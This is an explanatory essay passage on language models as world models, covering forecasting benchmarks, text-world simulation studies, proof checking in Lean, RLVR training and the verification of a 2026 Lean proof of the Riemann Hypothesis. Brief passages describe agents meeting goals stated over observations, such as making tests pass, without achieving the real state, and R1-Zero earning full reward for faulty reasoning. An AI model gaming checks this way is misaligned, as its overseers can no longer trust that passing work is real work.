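A language-model agent, such as one that writes software or books travel, breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. It usually chooses its words partly at random, and it sees only part of the state, such as the output of a command or a message from a customer. Cifuentes extends the theorem to both conditions, provided δ is below 1/2. But the goals in his proof still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. He points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world. If a faulty stove always displays "lit", an agent whose goal is to see that word needs to know nothing about the burner. People give language-model agents many goals of this kind, such as making a set of tests pass or getting a customer to say she is satisfied.

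Real environments also change over time, and some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible, so an agent can't always return to an earlier state and try again. The most serious difficulty is the assumption about competence. Applying the theorem to a language-model agent would require showing that the agent does well across the whole family of goals used in the proof. High scores on familiar programming tasks don't show this, since an agent could earn them with habits that work only on such tasks. And an agent that did meet the condition for software would have a transition model of software, which might tell us nothing about its knowledge of chemistry.

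*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to think that general-purpose agents need world models, but says that there is still no general-purpose world model for the text-based environments where language-model agents work. The project therefore trains a language model specifically to predict the next state of such an environment. The model can serve as a separate simulator or as part of the agent.

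The theorem is more useful as a limit on what agents can do. An agent can't be reliable across many long plans in a field unless it has somehow learned how things in that field respond to actions. Where nobody can learn an accurate enough model in advance, Richens and colleagues conclude that the agent must keep learning while it acts, and it can't learn faster than its environment responds.

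## How well language models predict real events and experiments

Sutton claimed that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The obvious test is to ask a model what will happen, wait, and compare its forecast with the outcome. This requires a fair way of scoring forecasts and some assurance that the model had no access to the outcome beforehand.

### Scoring a forecast

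For a yes-or-no question, forecasters commonly use the Brier score. Let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and let the outcome be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a coin-flip forecast of 0.5 costs 0.25 either way. If the true probability of the event is q, the expected score is:

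q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when p = q, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they actually believe. The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is. In the kitchen where a whistling kettle falls silent within a minute 95 times out of 100, somebody who always answers 0.95 has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. They can get this excellent-looking score by knowing only that frequency, and nothing else about kettles or cooks. We therefore learn little from a Brier score until we compare it with other forecasters' scores on the same questions. Even then, we can't tell from a good score whether the forecaster understands why things happen or only knows how often they do.

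The safest way to keep the answer out of the training text is to ask about the future. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, runs its AI benchmark on open questions for this reason. Waiting for answers is slow, so many researchers instead ask about past events that occurred after the model's training data ends. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on these tests because many of the studies that use them report that later information leaked in. For example, a search for old news might return an article updated after the event. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, address leakage by training a series of models, each only on text available at a given date.

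### Simulating text games

Predictions are easy to test in text games because the program running the game supplies the true next state. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 games about common sense and elementary science. GPT-4 received a full description of the current state and an action, usually with the rules of the game, and had to write out the next state. In one example, the player turns on a sink with a cup in it. The action directly changes the sink from off to on, and the cup then fills with water without further action from the player.

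GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of the changes caused directly by an action, but no more than 49.7% of the changes the environment produced on its own. When it had to predict both together, it was right in at most 59.9% of the cases where something changed. It handled simple on-off properties well and made most of its mistakes on properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. At 59.9% per step, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is less than 1%.

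Without rules in the prompt explaining how the environment works, GPT-4 predicted at most 24.4% of the environment's own changes, about half as many as with them.

Four of the researchers also tried the task on five games and averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because they chose the games where GPT-4 had been worst at predicting direct changes. *RLVR-World* (2025) later trained a language model on the same benchmark by rewarding correct predictions. This improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 34.7 points when nothing in the game changed, but by only 8.9 points when something did.

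*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models over many turns in five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), school science (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). The model had to predict the next response from the history of actions and responses. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

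| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records of another model, GPT-4o, acting in each of the first four environments. They used 40,000 records for each of the first three and 70,000 for the shop. For the software tools, they used a public set of 160,000 examples. Accuracy in the first three environments stopped improving much after about 20,000 records, but for the software tools it was still rising at 160,000.

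Training raises scores partly by teaching models the environment's wording. A model that correctly predicts that a drawer is open but phrases it differently from the game gets no credit. Three examples raised GPT-5's accuracy in SciWorld from 13% to 49%, presumably by showing it the expected format, since so few examples can't teach a model much about how the world works. On the software tools, the untrained models never matched a response exactly, but they scored between 6% and 14% on a measure based on shared words. The trained Qwen model scored 79% on that measure. Training clearly taught it a great deal, but these figures don't show how much of that was about what happens and how much was about how the environment describes it.

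A second test is less sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues had an agent carry out a whole task inside the model's simulation, then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means the replayed actions succeeded as often as actions chosen in the real environment. Averaged over seven agents, the trained Qwen model's ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop.

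WebShop is harder because a search can return a huge variety of products, and what a shop stocks can't be deduced from the rules. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. It seems that GPT-4o could predict roughly how a shop works, but not which products this one stocked.

Predictions also got worse when an agent behaved unusually. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues explain that weaker agents take pointless actions that GPT-4o rarely took, so the training records contain few examples of their results. In another experiment, they kept the number of SciWorld records the same but took them from four agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, although the agent succeeded so rarely that both figures are noisy. The taxi networks trained only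 on shortest paths had the same problem with detours.

The simulations were good enough to help agents complete tasks. In WebShop, where buying an item ends the task, an agent could simulate the purchase first and hold off if the model predicted failure. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. However, all these environments are programs or collections of recorded responses, and researchers can generate as many training examples as they like, far more than a laboratory can provide.

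### Predicting the results of experiments

Real experiments are a better test of Sutton's claim because their outcomes depend on nature or human behavior. Researchers have mostly used completed experiments, so they need to check that the model isn't repeating a published result from its training data.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tested language models and neuroscientists on pairs of abstracts. Each pair contained a real abstract and a copy with the findings changed. The models identified the real findings more often than the neuroscientists did. Luo and colleagues checked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none.

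Hewitt and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of survey experiments in the United States, in which researchers show people different messages and compare their answers. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of simulated participants would. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones, including for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended.

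Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models and human experts could predict which of two ideas for improving an AI system would do better on standard benchmarks. They used papers published after their base model's training cutoff. Their model, which they had fine-tuned on earlier comparisons and which could search the literature, beat the experts. Leading models without this training did no better than chance. This is a reason not to treat the ability to predict experiments as something a model either has or lacks.

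These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't predict what will happen. But a model could achieve them without a detailed understanding of brains, voters or neural networks. Fields have regularities, such as which brain areas usually respond to which tasks, and a model trained on thousands of papers can learn them better than a specialist who has read hundreds. Choosing between two finished abstracts is also much easier than predicting a result from the experimental design alone, because there are only two possibilities. And published experiments are an unusual sample, since many that failed were never published.

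### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments avoid most contamination problems because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. Entrants usually combine one or more language models with software that searches for news and data, so the tournaments test what a model can predict after researching the question, rather than from its training alone.

In early 2026, Metaculus compared a bot team with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bot team combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. It scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03.

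The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though only 21 questions were numerical. Combining forecasts also helped the professionals, but even individually, nine of the ten scored higher than every bot.

On September 5th 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that he spent less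 than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

The cup is weaker evidence than the result suggests. Its human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters, and the winner of a single season may have been lucky. The cup also lasts only four months, so it can't test forecasts several years ahead.

### ForecastBench and the market price

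ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked first, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

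Half of the benchmark's questions are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May. The Institute thinks language models may have an advantage here because answering them mostly involves looking up data and calculating how often something has happened. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern novel, one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

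Cassi's system and the superforecasters were "statistically indistinguishable" in the sense that a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. The data therefore give no good reason to reject equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16.

The human forecasts also date from 2024, and the comparison uses a statistical adjustment to allow for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

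A more interesting problem concerns what the forecasters were told. For each market question, ForecastBench supplies the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, which is already a good forecast. In Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analyst calculated how well somebody would do by simply repeating that price. The benchmark's scale is the Brier Index, which Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes as running from 0 to 100%, with 50% for somebody who always guesses coin-flip odds and 100% for perfect foresight. In August 2026, the scores on market questions were:

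| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Typical baseline model, without the market price | 51.5 |
| Typical baseline model, with the market price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the market price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own baseline models lack the tools that other entries use. Without the market price, they were barely more accurate than a coin flip, and when given the price, they would still have done better by copying it. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had seen. None was significantly more accurate after he corrected for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both were significantly more accurate than the price before that correction.

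The best AI system probably improves the market's forecast about as much as the best humans do, but most systems make it worse. Dominus notes that a forecast close to the price is not proof of copying, because a good independent forecast would also be close. Still, a high score on these questions is weaker evidence of a model's own knowledge of the world than it appears, since much of the knowledge behind it may have come from the traders who set the price.

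### Models that have read nothing recent

Another way to keep the answers out of the training data is to train a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In principle, everything since then is in the future for this model, and we already know what happened.

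Researchers gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how surprising the text was to the model in bits per byte, which is the pretraining loss averaged over bytes instead of tokens. Events after 1930 were more surprising than earlier ones, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the surprise levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models with several earlier cutoffs.

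*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, explains that such a curve depends on how much of the record of each year was in the training text. Lower surprise at the events of 1935 than at those of 1960 therefore doesn't show that a model can predict five years ahead better than thirty. The Chinese model's surprise began to rise before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up much of its later training text stop in 1820. Models without that cutoff also showed a rise. A description of an event in 1960 may also be surprising because it contains names and words that nobody used in 1930.

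Leakage is a problem here too, because old books can have modern introductions and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list his legislation, and the larger version can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Yet when asked about the future, talkie calls a second world war unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. It describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, though most people in 1930 would not have predicted much better.

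The most valuable test would be whether such a model can anticipate a discovery. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They report no results, so Zahavy's claim that language models can't make this kind of jump remains untested.

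The closest result from models trained on pre-1931 text is in programming, which did not exist in 1930. Given several examples in Python, the models occasionally wrote a correct program. In the best case, the model talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a real but tiny generalisation to something absent from the training text. The other successes were also one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

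Larger models may do better. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. It would still be hard to test fairly whether such a model can make discoveries, because the people writing the prompts know the answer. For example, asking a model trained on text up to 1911 what a physicist in a falling box would feel gives it the idea that Einstein had to think of himself.

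### Base rates and mechanisms

Language models can predict a good deal about what will happen, so Sutton's claim is too strong if taken literally. They do best on kinds of events that people have recorded many times, as in text games after training, economic statistics and familiar types of experiment. With access to current news, the best systems also predict political and economic events over a few months about as well as skilled people do.

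Much of this success seems to come from knowing how often things happen. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that AI's main advantage is its speed and capacity for research, and that it can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates and detailed analysis where a person would have to rely on judgement.

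This method is sound, and good human forecasters use it too. It requires some understanding. To forecast whether a hantavirus outbreak will spread beyond a ship, a forecaster has to decide whether to count all outbreaks, only those on ships, or only those of viruses that rarely pass between people. Choosing well depends on knowing something about how viruses spread. But a good forecast doesn't show whether a model knows the mechanisms, since forecasts can be accurate without that knowledge. The network that forecast orbits almost perfectly did so without learning Newton's law.

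Base rates are least helpful when something has no precedent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI progress as an example. Leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. Some of the staff think these misses may be one large error rather than many separate ones, since different AI abilities tend to improve together. Others suspect that reasoning from general principles predicts AI progress better than the usual method of starting from history and adjusting slightly.

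Questions about what would happen if somebody acted differently are a better way to tell the two kinds of knowledge apart. About a year before the post, the Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would affect the chance of another, than on ordinary ones. Its staff expected newer systems to have improved but thought they were still behind the best humans.

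Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the causal question. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad for reasons unrelated to the winner. The hospital example has the same problem, except that doctors make the choice there instead of voters. A forecaster could allow for this by estimating the result separately for each combination of relevant circumstances, which would be exhausting for a person but easy for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

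Each real election happens only once, so researchers can't rerun it with one decision changed to test a model's causal forecasts. The Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. They can then compare the model's forecasts with the true effects, which is possible only because a program runs the world that the model is predicting.

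## How a mechanical checker supports learning in mathematics and code

Freeciv gives exact answers about cause and effect because a program runs the game. In mathematics and much of programming, a program can also judge whether a proposed answer is right. In his 2001 essay, Sutton gave a practical reason for AI systems to verify their own knowledge. If they don't, people have to find and correct the mistakes, and the system can never grow beyond what people can keep track of. A database may contain "Birds have wings", but it has no way to check whether that is true.

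Many early chess programs consisted of hand-written rules about which moves to make in which positions. As the rules multiplied, they interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant repair. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, instead searched through the positions that each move could lead to, so nobody had to tell it which moves were good. But people had tuned the formula it used to score positions, and Deep Blue could not test that formula. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, could improve its own scoring formula. Both programs relied on rules that fix what each move does. Sutton contrasts this with taking a bagel to a colleague's office, where the outcome is uncertain because she may not be there.

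The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* covers a 2026 talk in which Sutton divided discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention. Language models can produce variations, but he said that without evaluation, a valuable new idea is lost because nothing recognises its value. The evaluator can be a person, such as someone choosing the best of several generated pictures, or a program that detects checkmate, a valid proof or a successful run of some code. Sutton therefore counts AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery. His criticism is of models that never test their output as they work, so it does not apply to a language model connected to a proof checker.

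### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, but nobody can read every proof they rely on. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, gives an example. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales decided that only a computer could settle the matter, so in 2003 he announced a project to check the whole proof by machine. He finished it in 2014.

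A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking proofs of this kind. The most popular one is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, which says that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It assumes `p ∧ q`, where ∧ means "and", calls the proof of this assumption h, and concludes `q ∧ p`. Lean treats a proof of "p and q" as a pair of proofs, one of p and one of q. The second line is the proof, which takes the two parts of h and puts them together in the opposite order. Lean then checks that the result is the kind of object the statement requires, much as a compiler checks that a function meant to return a number doesn't return a word. If we forgot the swap and wrote `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, Lean would reject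 the proof, because the first part would prove p where the statement requires q.

Longer proofs would be too tedious to write in this much detail, so Lean has two layers. The outer layer, the elaborator, is large, and anyone can extend it. It turns shortcuts into a fully detailed proof and can often find short proofs like this one by itself. The inner layer, the kernel, is small and only checks the detailed proof, step by step. If a bug in the elaborator produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it, so users have to trust only the kernel.

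The kernel applies fixed rules of logic, and nearly all mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms besides these rules. The first makes two statements equal if they imply each other. The second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same, and the third lets them pick an object from any collection that isn't empty. Someone who hasn't finished a proof can type "sorry" in place of the missing part. Lean then adds an axiom to the list of those the theorem depends on, so anyone who prints the list can see that the proof has a gap.

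De Moura told the Simons Foundation that mathematicians love Lean most because it lets them work with people they have never met. One person plans a large proof, and strangers around the world fill in the pieces. The planner doesn't need to know whether these contributors, who may also be language models, are any good at mathematics.

### Searching with an unreliable generator

Suppose a language model's attempts to prove a theorem are right one time in a thousand. A mathematician who had to read the attempts would soon give up. With a proof checker, we can simply make many attempts:

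chance of at least one right answer in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

With 2,000 independent attempts, there is an 86% chance that at least one is right, and the checker will find it. The wrong attempts only waste computing time, because the checker rejects them. If a laboratory experiment replaced the checker, some wrong answers would get through.

The attempts may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem may fail in the same way every time. Suppose that for half of all theorems the model succeeds once in 500 attempts, and for the other half it never succeeds. Its average success rate is still one in a thousand, but 2,000 attempts now produce a proof only 49% of the time. More attempts won't help with the theorems it never proves. This is why Patel thought it so important that a model first learn from human writing, which gives it some chance of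 producing work that the checker will accept.

The same kind of search works for code, where the checker is usually a test suite, which runs the new code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right ones. Lean can also prove facts about code. In the slides *Lean* (March 2026), de Moura describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, in Lean. The new version passed the tests, and the AI then proved that the code was correct for every possible input. No number of tests can do that, although the proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which could define "correct" wrongly.

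### Training on the checker's verdicts

A search like this doesn't change the model, so the next theorem takes just as many attempts. In RLVR, an algorithm updates the model's weights, using the checker's verdicts on a sample of attempts as rewards.

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a popular method for this update in 2024. It compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same problem:

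score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the checker accepts two of eight attempts, so that two have a reward of 1 and six have a reward of 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Then:

accepted attempts: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73

rejected attempts: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the two accepted attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the six rejected ones, in proportion to these scores. A success scores higher when it is rarer, so if only one of the eight attempts had been accepted, it would have scored +2.65.

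If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time. Developers therefore have to find problems that the model can solve only some of the time, and replace them as it improves.

Each score also carries little information. It doesn't show which steps of a proof were useful, so an accepted proof may contain a pointless detour that the algorithm will reinforce too. Patel's estimate of about one bit per attempt is roughly right when one attempt in four succeeds (0.8 bits), but when only one in a thousand succeeds, each attempt provides about 0.01 bits on average. Pretraining, by contrast, gets some information from every token.

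The signal is valuable because it comes from the checker and doesn't depend on what people would write, as pretraining does. RLVR pushes a model towards what the checker accepts, whether or not anybody has ever written anything similar. Sutton's complaint that language models only mimic people therefore describes pretraining reasonably well, but not RLVR.

### AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, was the first system to reach a high standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by learning from a mechanical proof checker, Lean. It combines a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Each proof that Lean accepted became training material. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because it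 was still a precise statement to prove or disprove.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest one, which only five contestants solved. A second system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The comparison with the contestants isn't quite fair, because people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have nine hours for all six. Meanwhile, it also continued to train on variations of the contest problems it had generated.

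DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, showed how far RLVR could go without formal proofs. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a base model without first fine-tuning it on examples of worked reasoning. A program rewarded it for correct final answers to mathematics problems, code that passed the tests, and responses in the required format. Its first-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches. Its pretraining text surely contained examples of people doing this, and the reward made the model do it more often. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek fine-tuned the released model on some readable examples before starting reinforcement learning.

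Lean checks every step of AlphaProof's proofs, but R1-Zero could reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still receive the full reward.

### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They test this by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts.

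An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes the model much better at A. But groups of eight attempts at B rarely contain a success, so training rarely reinforces the unusual approach that B requires, and the habits that work on A may replace it.

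Two replies followed in the same year. Researchers at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it then solved some problems that the base model could not solve no matter how many attempts it made. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the measure. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the models trained with RLVR did better than the base models.

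The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half of the time, so it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step and would find the proof with unlimited attempts, but nobody has unlimited attempts, so for practical purposes the trained model can do something new. Yue and colleagues' finding still matters because it shows that training can narrow the range of approaches a model tries, and an open problem may need an unusual one.

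### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20th 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

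This sum has a finite value only for some numbers s, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to nearly all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that these other points all have a real part of 1/2. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and if he was right, the spread is about as even as it could be. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000. Alpöge's proof also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

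According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the resulting argument. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes. A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would violate this limit, so there are none. The zeta function's symmetry then rules out nontrivial zeros with a real part less than 1/2.

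Kristjan Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* describes about six weeks of unusually intense work, in which Alpöge supplied the original strategy and Claude later came up with several crucial steps. This division of credit comes from Alpöge himself, who wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and acknowledged that he was not an expert in some of the mathematics it had used.

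People had good reasons to be suspicious of the proof. Many others have wrongly claimed to have proved the hypothesis, and this proof came from an employee of a company that had gone public that week. It also came much earlier than expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested a month before that people and AI might manage it by 2050. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on anyone's reputation or motives.

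### How mathematicians checked it

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. They ask whether the statement in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is the one stated, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet asked all four questions about many of the results that OpenAI had released in October.

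Stating the Riemann Hypothesis was the easy part, because Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of it, which Alpöge had not written. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in both Lean and number theory had carefully examined this statement.

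Compiling the code took more work. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a Lean project records exactly which versions of Lean and its libraries it uses, so that other people can compile it independently. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the announcement. He also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof.

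A proof could compile and still prove the wrong thing, for instance if somebody changed a definition to make the statement trivial. The community therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that this statement matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. The proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

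The kernel could still be wrong, and it has had bugs in the past. Programmers have written other versions in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Sutherland ran several of them, including nanoda, written in Rust, which accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche, which took a little over three minutes on 64. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. That proof protects against a flaw in Lean's logic as well as a programming mistake.

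They also ran these checks on a file containing only the proof, with no code that could run. This was sensible because Lean code can execute commands as it compiles, and a malicious author might use them to interfere with the check.

None of the kernels rejected anything, but a few of the runs hit problems. An older version of con-leche produced no result because it could not process one kind of definition in the proof, and a third kernel ran out of its allotted steps on five files until Sutherland raised the limit. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on his university's computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that they all finished without errors on November 21st.

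Although Claude had helped write the proof, both men could use Claude Code to run their checks because the kernels, not Claude Code, determined whether the proof passed. Sutherland and Rubinstein also published everything needed to repeat their work, and other people reached the same result independently of them. On November 21st, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

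It seems safe to agree. Mossel's worry that a "discovery" may already be in the training text also matters little here. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years without finding one, so Claude can't have copied it. It is much less clear how much Lean helped to find the proof, rather than to convince everyone else that it was correct.

### What remains for people to do

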